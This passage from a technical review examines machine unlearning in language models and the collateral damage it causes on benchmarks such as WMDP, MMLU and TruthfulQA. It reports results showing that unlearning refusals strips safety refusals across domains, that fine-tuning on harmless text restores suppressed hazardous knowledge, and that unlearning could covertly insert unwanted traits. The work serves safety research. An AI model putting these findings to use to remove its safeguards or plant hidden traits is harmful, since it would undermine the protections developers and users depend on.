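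Squires and colleagues list earlier results that rely mainly on such single-purpose measures. Under certain linear assumptions, two measures for each hidden variable can be enough to identify the whole structure without any intervention, provided that each measure depends on only one hidden variable. Yao, Huang and colleagues, in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, say that such a measure "exclusively measures" its variable. They propose checking that the hazard score gives no further information about G once H is known. This check requires the true values of H and G, which a researcher has in a simulation but not for a language model, where the tests were supposed to find them.

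### Four explanations of a joint fall

When both scores fall, at least four things could have happened. Each leaves different traces elsewhere.

| Explanation | What the update changed | What else a researcher should find |
|---|---|---|
| Direct damage to both | H and G, by separate routes | The ratio of the two falls varies between methods, and a more careful method can lower the hazard score alone |
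| Hazardous knowledge supports general ability | H, and G as a consequence | Every method that removes H costs some G, and teaching the model H again brings G back |
| Shared test content | H only | The general losses are in questions close to the hazardous subjects, and the fall disappears without those questions |
| Damage to answering | The step from knowledge to answer | Scores recover when the questions have another format or wording |

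These explanations can hold together, and some of their predictions overlap. If H supports G, or if the tests share content, the two scores should fall in a fixed ratio, because every change starts with H. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test can provide evidence against both explanations but cannot distinguish between them. A fixed ratio is also weak evidence if the updates were all alike. For example, twenty settings of one unlearning method, with the same forget set, might damage H and G in the same proportion every time.

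What counts as shared content is sometimes a matter of judgment. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten bioweapons should be able to say if Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is both a common medicine and a potential weapon. If the model fails this question, one researcher could count that as successful unlearning and another as collateral damage.

There is already evidence that unlearning can damage a model's ability to answer questions. Hu and colleagues take ordinary MMLU questions and replace wrong options with terms from the forget set. In their example, the correct answer to an abstract algebra question is 4, and the wrong option 2 is replaced with "Mpro", a coronavirus enzyme. The mathematics is the same and the wrong option is arguably easier to reject, but some unlearned models answer such questions wrongly or at random.

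Hu and colleagues also join a question about Harry Potter to one about a different series of novels. Models trained to forget Harry Potter give much less information about the other series than when they are asked about it alone. They evidently still have the knowledge, since they can use it when the Harry Potter question is absent, so simply losing H or G would not explain the drop.

Even when scores go up, it can be hard to tell whether an intervention improved a supporting ability or fixed a problem with answering. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on roughly 500 examples of instruction-following, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems improved. This fits the chain in which instruction-following supports mathematics. But the models may only have become better at presenting answers in the form the test required, which Jin and colleagues suggest explains some reported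 gains in mathematics.

### When the general score does not change

A stable general score is good for the people who will use the model, but it is rather weak evidence that H and G are separate.

The score can stay level because changes cancel out. Training on the retain texts may make the model better at some subjects, such as history, while training on the forget texts makes it worse at others, such as biology. The average can then stay at 58%. In the equation for the general score, d·ΔG combines the changes in many abilities, and these can sum to zero even when almost none of them is zero.

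The general test may also never trigger the damage. RMU disrupts activations mainly on text that resembles the forget set. An algebra question normally doesn't resemble it, so the model answers as before. This reflects a difference in the text of the questions, and the knowledge needed to answer them could still overlap a good deal. When "Mpro" appears among the answer options, the model can get the algebra question wrong too.

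Alternatively, general ability may use hazardous knowledge but have a substitute for it. A model might answer a question about vaccines either from a textbook fact or by reasoning from how a virus infects cells. If an update removes the knowledge of how the virus infects cells, the model can still use the textbook fact, and its score doesn't change. The loss would appear only after a second update removed the textbook fact.

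Dependence can also run the other way, with hazardous knowledge relying on general ability. Following a protocol for reconstructing a virus requires some cell biology, but a person can forget the protocol and still remember the cell biology. Similarly, even if hazardous knowledge depended completely on general ability, a precise enough update would lower only the hazard score. The stable general score therefore shows, at most, that the model can do the general test without the hazardous knowledge. To find out whether the model could keep the hazardous knowledge without general ability, a researcher would have to damage general ability and then test the hazardous knowledge.

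### Learning what an intervention hit

The last section's conditions for a proper intervention require a researcher to know what the intervention affects. Eaton and Murphy showed in *Exact Bayesian Structure Learning from Uncertain Interventions* (2007) that researchers can sometimes learn this from the same data they use to learn the causal structure. Their problem came from molecular biology, where a chemical meant for one protein may affect several.

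They draw a graph with two layers, the top with one node for each intervention and the bottom with the ordinary variables, such as protein levels. Arrows can run from an intervention to any ordinary variable and from one ordinary variable to another, but never to an intervention. A fat-handed intervention has arrows to several variables. Their algorithm considers every possible graph and computes the probability of each arrow, which is practical for up to about 20 variables.

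The method separates direct effects from indirect ones by assuming that an intervention changes only some of the mechanisms and leaves others stable for comparison. Suppose a chemical changes proteins A and B. If B still depends on A exactly as it did before, an arrow from the chemical to A is enough to explain both changes. If the relation between A and B has also changed, the graph also needs an arrow from the chemical to B.

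Eaton and Murphy first tried this on simulated data from five linked variables. Without any intervention, four different graphs fit the data equally well. They forced one variable, A, into its "off" state but did not tell the algorithm which variable they had changed. With enough data, the algorithm found both the target and the correct graph, though it needed more data than an algorithm that was given the target.

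They also used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in human T-cells, a type of immune cell, from six chemical interventions and three conditions without a specific target. The algorithm identified the known target of five of the six chemicals. Although scientists had chosen the chemicals for their precision, the algorithm found that they typically also affected some of the target's immediate neighbours.

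In *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, a longer draft, Eaton and Murphy compared this model with one that assumed each chemical hit only its intended protein. The model with learned targets was better at predicting measurements it had not seen but worse at recovering the accepted network of links between proteins, scoring 0.714 against 0.816 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eaton and Murphy note that the accepted network leaves out hidden variables and feedback. They had a clearer success with gene activity in 327 leukaemia patients, treating each subtype of the disease as an intervention on 271 genes. For the two subtypes with a known genetic cause, the method ranked the right gene first.

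Unlearning researchers have the same practical problem, an intervention whose targets they don't fully know. But in a cell, one protein acts on another and biologists can measure both, whereas a model's WMDP score has no effect on its MMLU score. Both scores depend on capabilities that nobody measures directly. An algorithm given only the scores might therefore draw an arrow between two tests because they depend on the same hidden ability. Eaton and Murphy seem to have had this problem with the T-cell data, where their analysis linked proteins that the accepted network does not connect, and they suspected hidden variables.

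They also suggest in their draft that an intervention that appears to hit many variables may have hit one hidden variable that influences them all, but they left that case to future work. Which of these happened is the main question when an update lowers scores on forty MMLU subjects at once, because the drops could come from forty separate losses or from one.

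## Benchmark scores before and after unlearning

The side effects of an unlearning method depend partly on its loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Most comparisons include gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) and RMU, or close variants of them. Gradient ascent and NPO make chosen texts less probable. RMU, the method used on Zephyr, scrambles the activations that those texts produce.

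### Making a text less probable

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary training raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. As Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, write it, training minimizes

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

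where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x.

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss as much as cutting it from one in ten to one in ten thousand. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the response.

The loss also doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. The model gives each token v a score z_v, and the token's probability is e^(z_v) divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. Training can lower that probability by reducing the token's own score or by raising the score of any other token. Yang and colleagues blame this freedom for the gibberish that unlearned models often produce. For example, Hu and colleagues applied a version of gradient ascent to a Zephyr model. When asked about Euler's theorem in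 number theory, the model gave a recognizable answer with the string "/\*\*\*\*\*\*/" scattered through it.

A common repair, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA + λ · (average over the retain set of −log π(y | x))

NPO instead weakens the push as it succeeds. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, give its loss as

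L_NPO = −(2/β) · average over the forget set of log σ(−β · log r)

Here r is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive constant. The slope of this loss with respect to log π is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), while the slope for gradient ascent is always 1. At the start r = 1, so the two slopes are equal. With β = 1, the NPO slope drops to 0.18 when the response is a tenth as probable as it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. NPO therefore does little to reduce a text's probability further once the text has become improbable. But it doesn't specify which responses should gain the lost probability, and it still changes weights that other responses use.

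### Why RMU disturbs harmless text

RMU's forget term pulls a layer's activations on forget text toward the fixed random vector c·u. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) analyzed how this affects the later layers. If every forget token's activation lands close to c·u, those layers receive almost the same input whatever the text is about, and the next-token scores become a fixed pattern plus some noise. Dang and colleagues argue that this leaves the model with little confidence in any token, so it answers wrongly or produces nonsense.

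Harmless text can get the same treatment if its activations resemble those of the forget set. Consider a single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. One training step on a forget token with input h_f changes W by an amount proportional to δ·h_fᵀ, where δ is the change in output that would lower the loss. For a harmless token with input h_b, the layer's output then changes by

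ΔW·h_b ∝ δ · (h_f · h_b)

The term in brackets is the dot product, which is large when two inputs point in similar directions. If h_b is as long as h_f and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the harmless token's output moves 80% as far as the hazardous one's, in the same direction. The harmless token's output is unchanged only if the two inputs are perpendicular. With Wikitext as the retain set, the retain term probably does little to counteract the shift.

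Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular tokens, while RMU pushes activations toward one meaningless vector regardless of the token. A single forget-set term can therefore disrupt how an RMU model processes a whole question. When Hu and colleagues inserted forget-set terms into MMLU questions, the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy rose slightly under gradient ascent, from 57.8% to 58.5%, and fell slightly under NPO, from 57.5% to 56.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these two methods had made the forget-set terms improbable as answers, so the inserted options were easier to reject.

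The choice of layer may make RMU's problem worse. Dang and colleagues found that RMU works poorly in middle and later layers, where activations are often longer than c and the forget term fails to converge. But Ronchetti says in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) that hazardous and harmless text from the same field share much of their representation in early and middle layers and diverge mainly in deeper ones. If that is right, RMU works best in the layers where the two are hardest to tell apart. Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the length of the activations and works in most layers, so researchers could try it deeper in the model.

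### The WMDP results by subject

One version of the WMDP paper has scores for individual MMLU subjects. It uses Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a close relative of RMU, so its figures differ a little from the RMU results for Zephyr. CUT replaces RMU's random direction with the difference between the activations for two prompts, "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and uses similar pairs for other hazardous topics. Li and colleagues tested CUT on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. All scores are percentages.

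| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Yi before | Yi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU average | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |

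After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr's MMLU virology score fell by 29.5 points, to slightly below chance. The drop was about twenty times as large as the drop in its MMLU average. Li and colleagues say that CUT "unlearns too much", because MMLU's questions on virology and computer security are introductory. But Zephyr's college biology score barely changed, so the damage to its knowledge of biology was quite narrow.

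Zephyr's average fell 1.5 points, from 58.5 to 57.0. If all 57 subjects count equally, the four in the table account for 0.8 points of that drop, and the other 53 lost an average of about 0.7 points each. The overall average doesn't show that the model could no longer answer virology questions.

The subject scores also allow a better estimate of how much of the drop in the hazard score could be due to collateral damage. Suppose, as before, that each point lost in virology or college biology lowers the hazard score by 0.3 points. Zephyr's losses in those subjects would then account for about 9 of the 36 points it lost on WMDP biology. This estimate no longer relies on a guess about which subjects were damaged, but the rate of 0.3 is still invented, and some of the virology loss may itself be a loss of hazardous knowledge.

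Yi lost more than Zephyr, and in more subjects. Its computer security score fell by 38 points, more than twice its fall on the cybersecurity test that Li and colleagues were trying to lower, and its college computer science score fell by 15. Yi is the larger model, but Li and colleagues also gave the retain term a weight of 5,000 for Zephyr and only 7 for Yi, so we can't tell from this comparison whether larger models are more entangled.

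These losses still compared well with the alternatives of the time. The same paper tested two of them, LLMU and SSD, on Zephyr, and both reduced general knowledge far more than the knowledge they targeted. LLMU cut MMLU to 45.2% and left WMDP biology at 59.5%, while SSD cut MMLU to 41.5% and left WMDP biology at 55.2%.

Li and colleagues also tried CUT on ordinary school subjects, with textbooks as the forget set. Removing law lowered Zephyr's score on professional and international law from 56.7% to 22.9%. Its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%, and its MMLU average fell by almost 8 points. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics lowered the mathematics score by only about one point, but that score had started at 34.6%, not far above guessing.

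Li and colleagues tried to check whether the hazardous knowledge was gone. They had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and both models did about as well on these as on WMDP, before and after unlearning. The effect therefore extends beyond the published questions, but the private ones have the same format, so damage to the models' ability to answer questions in that format would lower both scores equally. They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the unlearned models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. But CUT distorts activations directly, so the classifiers could fail even if the knowledge were still in the weights. When Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model that Zephyr is based on, and then trained it further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered.

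### How much damage newer methods do

A reader of the 2026 literature could reasonably conclude that collateral damage is now a minor problem. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. They reported 28.20% and 57.50% for RMU on the same tests. Most users would probably accept an MMLU loss of less than one point.

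Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, doesn't change the model's weights. It first sorts the forget texts into topics. A small separate model then compares each user's question with those topics. If the question is close enough to one, GUARD-IT rotates the main model's activations away from the forget material. Otherwise it leaves them alone. When they instead applied one steering vector to every input in tests on fictional authors, the smallest model's score for retained ability fell to zero.

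Because unflagged questions go to the original model, all of the 0.85-point loss on MMLU must come from questions that the gate flagged. If the model had been getting 59% of those right and dropped to guessing, the gate would have flagged about 2.5% of MMLU, or nearly one and a half subjects' worth of questions. A loss concentrated in computer security would produce a similar drop, so we can't rule one out from the average alone.

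The gate also limits what we can infer from the result about the model's knowledge. A system that detects questions about hacking and spoils the answers could leave MMLU scores almost unchanged even if knowledge of hacking and of computer security were inseparable in the weights. Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the model's parameters, and they intend the method for companies that keep their weights private, a purpose it may serve well.

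Ronchetti offers better evidence for the optimistic view, because his method does change the weights. He runs harmless questions from the hazardous field through the model and finds the main directions of their activations in each layer he plans to edit. He then restricts the weight change to directions perpendicular to these, so the dot product above is zero for any activation lying within the protected directions. In the layers he edited, an average of 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the harmless activations, which left most dimensions available for the edit.

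A version of gradient ascent restricted in this way reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, while accuracy on matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. Gemma-3-4B's compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A second version, which edits the weights in a single step, kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the harmless questions but lowered Gemma's WMDP cybersecurity score by only 2 points, from 41.1%, and a Granite model's by about 7, from 38.4%. Those drops are about an eighth of Gemma's margin over the 25% expected from guessing and half of Granite's, so the high accuracy on harmless questions may partly reflect how little the edit removed.

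Other recent results are much worse. Yang and colleagues compared methods on Zephyr, all of which included training on a retain set, and reduced WMDP biology scores to between 25% and 28%. MMLU fell from 58.5% to 44.4% with gradient difference, 49.4% with RMU, 50.1% with NPO and 52.6% with their own method, which also refuses questions it detects as being about unlearned material.

Li and colleagues report that RMU lowers Zephyr's MMLU score by about 1 point, while Turani and colleagues report 1.4 points and Yang and colleagues report 9. This gap between laboratories is about as large as the gap between the best and worst methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues removed more of the targeted knowledge, since their RMU model scored 25.6% on WMDP biology and Li and colleagues' scored 31.2%. RMU's collateral damage has no single value even for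 one model, and the small figures show what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a typical run does.

### Questions where forget and retain material overlap

MMLU contains few questions close to the forget set. BLUR, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, creates such questions by mixing forget-set material with other material, as with the planted answer options. It also joins a hazardous question to an unrelated college-level one and measures how much the wording of the unlearned model's answer to the college question overlaps with the original model's. For a Zephyr model treated with gradient ascent, the overlap was 23% for the college question alone and 6% when a hazardous question was added. For NPO, it fell from 19% to 6%.

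Some of that fall may come from asking two things at once. Hu and colleagues give no matching figure for the original model, whose answers would presumably change a little too. They also measured perplexity, which here is high when the original model would have given an answer's wording a low probability. The original Zephyr's answers to the college questions had a perplexity of 1.4. Perplexity was 108 after gradient ascent and 101 after NPO, even though both methods left MMLU accuracy at about 57.5%. A model can evidently pick the right letter on MMLU and still be unable to write a normal sentence about the same kind of subject.

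Hu and colleagues also trained the unlearned models further on harmless text. After gradient ascent, Zephyr's answers to hazardous questions shared 12% of their wording with the original answers. This rose to 15% with further training on twenty paragraphs of Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text, to 17% with general college biology, and to 31% with text that was loosely related to the forget set but didn't contain the answers. At least some of what gradient ascent suppressed was therefore still in the weights.

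Kale and Harris (2026) test the overlap more directly in *ConceptGuard*. They take 68 concepts that have both harmful and harmless uses, such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis, and build 2,583 pairs of examples, each with a harmful and a harmless use of one concept. They train a model on both halves, apply an unlearning method to the harmful half, and have GPT-5.4 score the model's answers for harmfulness and helpfulness from 0 to 1.

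Kale and Harris also train a copy of the model on the harmless half alone, which allows a comparison that is impossible for knowledge from ordinary training. The copy shows what a nearly surgical removal would look like, because it had the same starting point and was trained on the same harmless examples but none of the harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the copy scored 0.05 for harmfulness and 0.67 for helpfulness. The best unlearning method, RMU, scored 0.21 and 0.52, so it left some of the harmful behaviour in place and removed some of the helpful behaviour. Gradient ascent reduced harmfulness to 0.08, but helpfulness fell to 0.22, lower than before the model was trained on any of the examples.

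Kale and Harris acknowledge that the benchmark has weaknesses. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method could partly separate them by style. That should have made the task easier, which makes the poor results more striking. But Kale and Harris did not tune the methods' settings, and the gap might shrink if they had. The examples also exclude the most serious hazards, such as bioterrorism.

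Within each model, mostly the same concepts separated well under all four methods, but these concepts differed between models. In Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications separated best under every method. In the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the best three under every method. Automation was among the best three for three of the methods in Qwen but among the worst three for all four in Llama. This pattern suggests that the damage depends partly on how each model represents the concepts, not only on the method.

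### Changes in truthfulness, sentiment and refusal

Unlearning can also change attributes that neither WMDP nor MMLU is meant to measure. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested RMU-style unlearning that pushes activations in a meaningful direction instead of a random one. To find a direction for truthfulness, they trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's activations. They then unlearned WMDP biology and cybersecurity by pushing the activations on hazardous text along that direction.

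| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Random direction | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Truthfulness direction | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |

TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and it has little to do with virology or hacking. The two updates have similar scores on WMDP and MMLU but differ by more than 6 points on TruthfulQA. Sentiment classification changed more. The original Zephyr correctly labelled 82.5% of negative film-review sentences as negative. After unlearning along a direction from negative to positive, it labelled only 43.9% correctly and mislabelled about as many as positive. Unlearning along a random direction, as a control, also lowered accuracy slightly, to 77.1%.

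Dang and colleagues see this as both a risk and an opportunity, since a developer could use unlearning to add a wanted trait or to slip in an unwanted one. For anyone using unlearning to validate a test, the choice of target direction is therefore a second intervention, made at the same time as the first. A random direction seems safer, because Dang and colleagues prove that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction drawn evenly from all possibilities is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept. But RMU, as the 2024 analysis describes it, draws every coordinate of u from between 0 and 1, so its vectors all point in broadly similar directions and the proof does not strictly cover them.

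Mushtaq and colleagues made a behaviour the target. They collected prompts from one domain that a model refused to answer, used the refusals as the forget set, and applied NPO. They then measured how often the model refused in seven domains. These are the percentages for Mistral-7B:

| Domain | Original | After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | After unlearning safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
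| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 |

Unlearning safety refusals lowered refusals about cybersecurity and bias by 57 points each, as much as it lowered safety refusals themselves. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered safety refusals by 30 points but barely changed bias refusals. A single mechanism behind all refusals would explain the first result better than the second. "Safety" may also be a broad label, since its prompts came from several general collections of harmful requests and overlap with the other domains.

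Adding refusals from the other domains as a retain set repaired some of the damage. Cybersecurity refusals rose to 69.5%, slightly above their original rate, but bias refusals recovered only to 56.5%.

MMLU scores barely changed throughout. In the safety run, the score went from 59.1% to 58.0% while refusals about bias fell by more than half. This stability is partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions of the model that had lost less than 3% on five MMLU subjects.

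## Searches for losses that standard benchmarks miss

A fixed benchmark can reveal damage only on the topics its questions cover, and only in the form those questions take. Several groups have therefore searched for losses directly.

### Questions written around the forget set

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) calls an unintended loss of this kind a knowledge hole. A question exposes such a hole if it makes sense, the original model answers it well but the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer.

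Ko and colleagues had a language model read each harmful text in the forget set, pick out a few technical terms and write a harmless question about each one. Given instructions for a pipe bomb, for example, the model could pick out potassium nitrate and write a question about its uses in farming. They call these questions adjacent probes.

For RMU, they took five terms from each of 200 passages in the WMDP biology corpus, which gave 1,000 questions. GPT-4o mini then discarded any question that made no sense or could be answered from one of the passages. Only 105 remained, probably because biology papers contain so much ordinary biology.

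This filter makes the test lenient about some losses. If a passage in the forget set explains what COVID-19 is, a model that can no longer explain it counts as having forgotten correctly, though most users would call that collateral damage. The test may also be too strict on some questions, because Ko and colleagues tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, which was probably trained on more of the corpus than these 200 passages. Some of the 105 questions may therefore concern material that Li and colleagues wanted the model to forget.

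GPT-4o mini graded each answer from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 7.8 on the adjacent probes and never got a 1. The unlearned Zephyr averaged 4.5, and 48 of its 105 answers got a 1, which usually means the answer was incomplete or nonsensical. The unlearned model's MMLU score was only 1.1 points lower than the original's.

| Method and model | Adjacent probes with lowest score | Latent probes with lowest score | MMLU before and after | TruthfulQA before and after |
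|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 55.3 → 55.3 |
| LLMU, Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 56.0 → 60.7 |
| Gradient ascent, Mistral-7B | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 56.0 → 58.1 |
| NPO, Mistral-7B | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 56.0 → 57.5 |

The Mistral rows are not directly comparable with the RMU row. The three Mistral runs used a forget set of 50 harmful answers on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, and their own set of 161 adjacent probes. All three also trained on a retain set.

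MT-Bench, a standard benchmark in which GPT-4 grades written answers out of 10, did show the damage. LLMU lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score from 6.7 to 5.1, but its MMLU score by only 2.3 points. RMU lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score from 7.3 to 7.0. MMLU may therefore miss some damage because its questions are multiple-choice, rather than because of the subjects they cover.

Adjacent damage also depended heavily on when training stopped. After 600 steps of LLMU, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget set, or about two of the 50 requests, and its average on the adjacent probes was 7.0, close to the original 7.3. By step 740, it gave no harmful answers to the forget set, but its adjacent average had fallen to 3.4.

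### A search that learns where the model fails

Adjacent probes can find damage only near the forget set. To look further away, Ko and colleagues trained another model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts toward whatever scored well. The main part of the score for a question q and the unlearned model's answer r was

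J(q, r) = 0 if q is not a valid question

J(q, r) = 10 if q is valid and r is gibberish

J(q, r) = 0 to 9 otherwise, with higher values for worse answers

Ko and colleagues gave extra points for new wording and new subject matter to discourage repetition in the search. They kept every question that reached J = 10, applied the same filter as before, and thinned out near-duplicates. They call the remaining questions latent probes. There were 75 for RMU, and the researchers gave the unlearned model's answers to 74 of them the lowest score.

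The 98.7% in the table comes from questions that had already produced gibberish during the search, so it mostly measures how reliably the same failures recur, not the failure rate on ordinary questions. The 45.7% comes closer to a failure rate, because nobody chose the adjacent probes for the answers they produced. But with 105 questions, it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and it applies only to questions about terms from papers like those in the forget set.

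The latent probes establish that the failures exist and that unlearning caused them, since the original Zephyr averaged 7.7 on the same questions. The search also found failures in a lightly treated model. After 400 steps of LLMU, Mistral still answered more than half of the harmful requests and scored almost normally on the adjacent probes, but it averaged only 1.7 on questions found by the search.

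The distance between these failures and the forget set varied by run. RMU's latent probes mostly concerned viruses, vaccines, diagnostics and epidemiology, so they were hardly more distant from the forget set than the adjacent probes. For Mistral, the search extended to cooking, folklore and entertainment. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the model treated with gradient ascent kept repeating the word "here".

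GPT-4o mini scored the questions during the search, filtered them and graded the final answers, so the search could have exploited quirks in its grading. Ko and colleagues checked this with a version of LLMU that changed all of Mistral's weights, using three OpenAI models as graders. The drops were similar across graders. Scores fell from 7.3–8.0 to 5.2–5.8 on adjacent probes, and from about 6.4 to about 2.4 on latent ones. Results varied more across random seeds than across graders. The adjacent average after unlearning had a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs, so one run of a method may do far more damage than the next.

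### Missing knowledge and disturbed answers

When asked how the cholera bacterium survives in the environment, the RMU model produced a string of broken words. A person who had forgotten the answer would say so or guess, so the gibberish looks more like damage to the model's ability to answer than a missing fact. This also fits RMU's method, which scrambles activations on text resembling the forget set. "Knowledge hole" may therefore be a misleading name for many of these failures, since the model may still have the knowledge.

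The failures also differ between methods in ways that match the training. LLMU trains a model to give irrelevant responses to harmful prompts. After LLMU, Mistral answered a question about keeping teeth healthy with a remark about people eating raw fish. On the latent probes, the LLMU model's answers averaged 2.7 out of 5 for fluency but 1.1 for relevance, while the RMU model's answers averaged about 1 for both.

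A single word from the forget set can be enough to disrupt an unlearned model's response to a harmless question. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) calls a model's ability to cope with such questions retain-robustness.

 

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a small test in which models that had unlearned the Challenger disaster were asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten when the word was capitalized. The model trained with JensUn, a method that teaches models to answer "No idea", inserted stray "No"s into six of the ten answers when the word was capitalized and two when it was not. Capitalization did not change the knowledge needed to answer, so at least part of the damage depended on how the word was written.

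*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that accept images as well as text. Its test tasks cover harmless subjects but copy the form of the forget-set answers, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B". They share hardly any facts with the forget set. After RMU, the quality score of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on these tasks fell by more than 79%, which is close to the largest possible fall on a scale that starts at 1. The model's scores on three general benchmarks fell only modestly.

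You et al. also propose a repair. It shields the most common patterns in the activations from the forget loss, and adds training on forget texts with the content words masked and the image blank. The repaired model kept over 98% of the original answer quality, and every attempt to extract unsafe answers from it still failed. But the tasks test the same generic patterns that the repair protects, so the result doesn't show whether neighbouring facts are preserved any better.

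### Why repairs and retain-set scores can mislead

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it further on the probes they had found. Ordinary training raised the adjacent average from 3.5 to 7.5, slightly above the original, but also brought back harmful answers to 10% of the forget set. Training with KL divergence, which penalises differences between two models' predictions, repaired more of the latent failures but brought back harmful answers to 90% of the forget set. The probes were harmless, so the model is unlikely to have learned the harmful material from them. Much of it had probably stayed in the weights, as in the experiments where Hu and colleagues recovered suppressed answers with unrelated text.

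A new search then found new failures. After ordinary training, 65.5% of the new latent probes got the lowest score, compared with 15% after the KL version. The KL version repaired the model more thoroughly, but it also undid most of the unlearning.

The researchers next added 600 latent and 100 adjacent probes to the retain set and unlearned again, repeating this for three rounds with new latent probes each time. Harmful answers stayed at zero. After the first round, the average on the 600 latent probes in the retain set had risen only from 1.1 to 2.2. The adjacent average was 6.1 after the first round, 2.4 after the second and 4.7 after the third. Even the 6.1 overstates performance, because most of the adjacent probes were now training data.

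Each round also produced new latent probes that averaged about 1.1. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that fixing old weaknesses creates new ones. They may be right, but the search keeps only failures, so the probes it finds would average close to 1 whether the model had thousands of weaknesses or a few dozen. Counting how many questions the search tried before finding each failure would be a better way to tell whether a repair had helped.

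TruthfulQA scores rose in all three Mistral runs, by as much as 4.7 points, while the model was losing the ability to answer questions about mushrooms and teeth. The scores rose because the retain set for those runs was all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so the model was trained on the test. With Wikitext as the retain set, RMU left Zephyr's TruthfulQA score unchanged. A score on the retain set only measures performance on material the model was trained to keep, and knowledge outside it may have fared much worse.

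### How far the damage spreads

Ko and colleagues worked with two forget sets. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used 100, which let them measure how damage changes with distance from the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They then ran unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B separately for each set, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model toward an adjusted version of its own predictions.

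Their main measure is perplexity, which for a passage of n tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · sum of log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If perplexity doubles, the model now gives the real tokens half the probability it used to, on a geometric average. Gradient ascent on Llama multiplied perplexity by 5.20 on the forget set, by 3.80 on other passages about the same topic, and by 2.42 on passages about other topics. The order was the same for every combination of model and method.

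To compare runs that forget by different amounts, Su and colleagues define a collateral damage ratio:

ρ = log(PPL after / PPL before, on the evaluation passages) / log(PPL after / PPL before, on the forget set)

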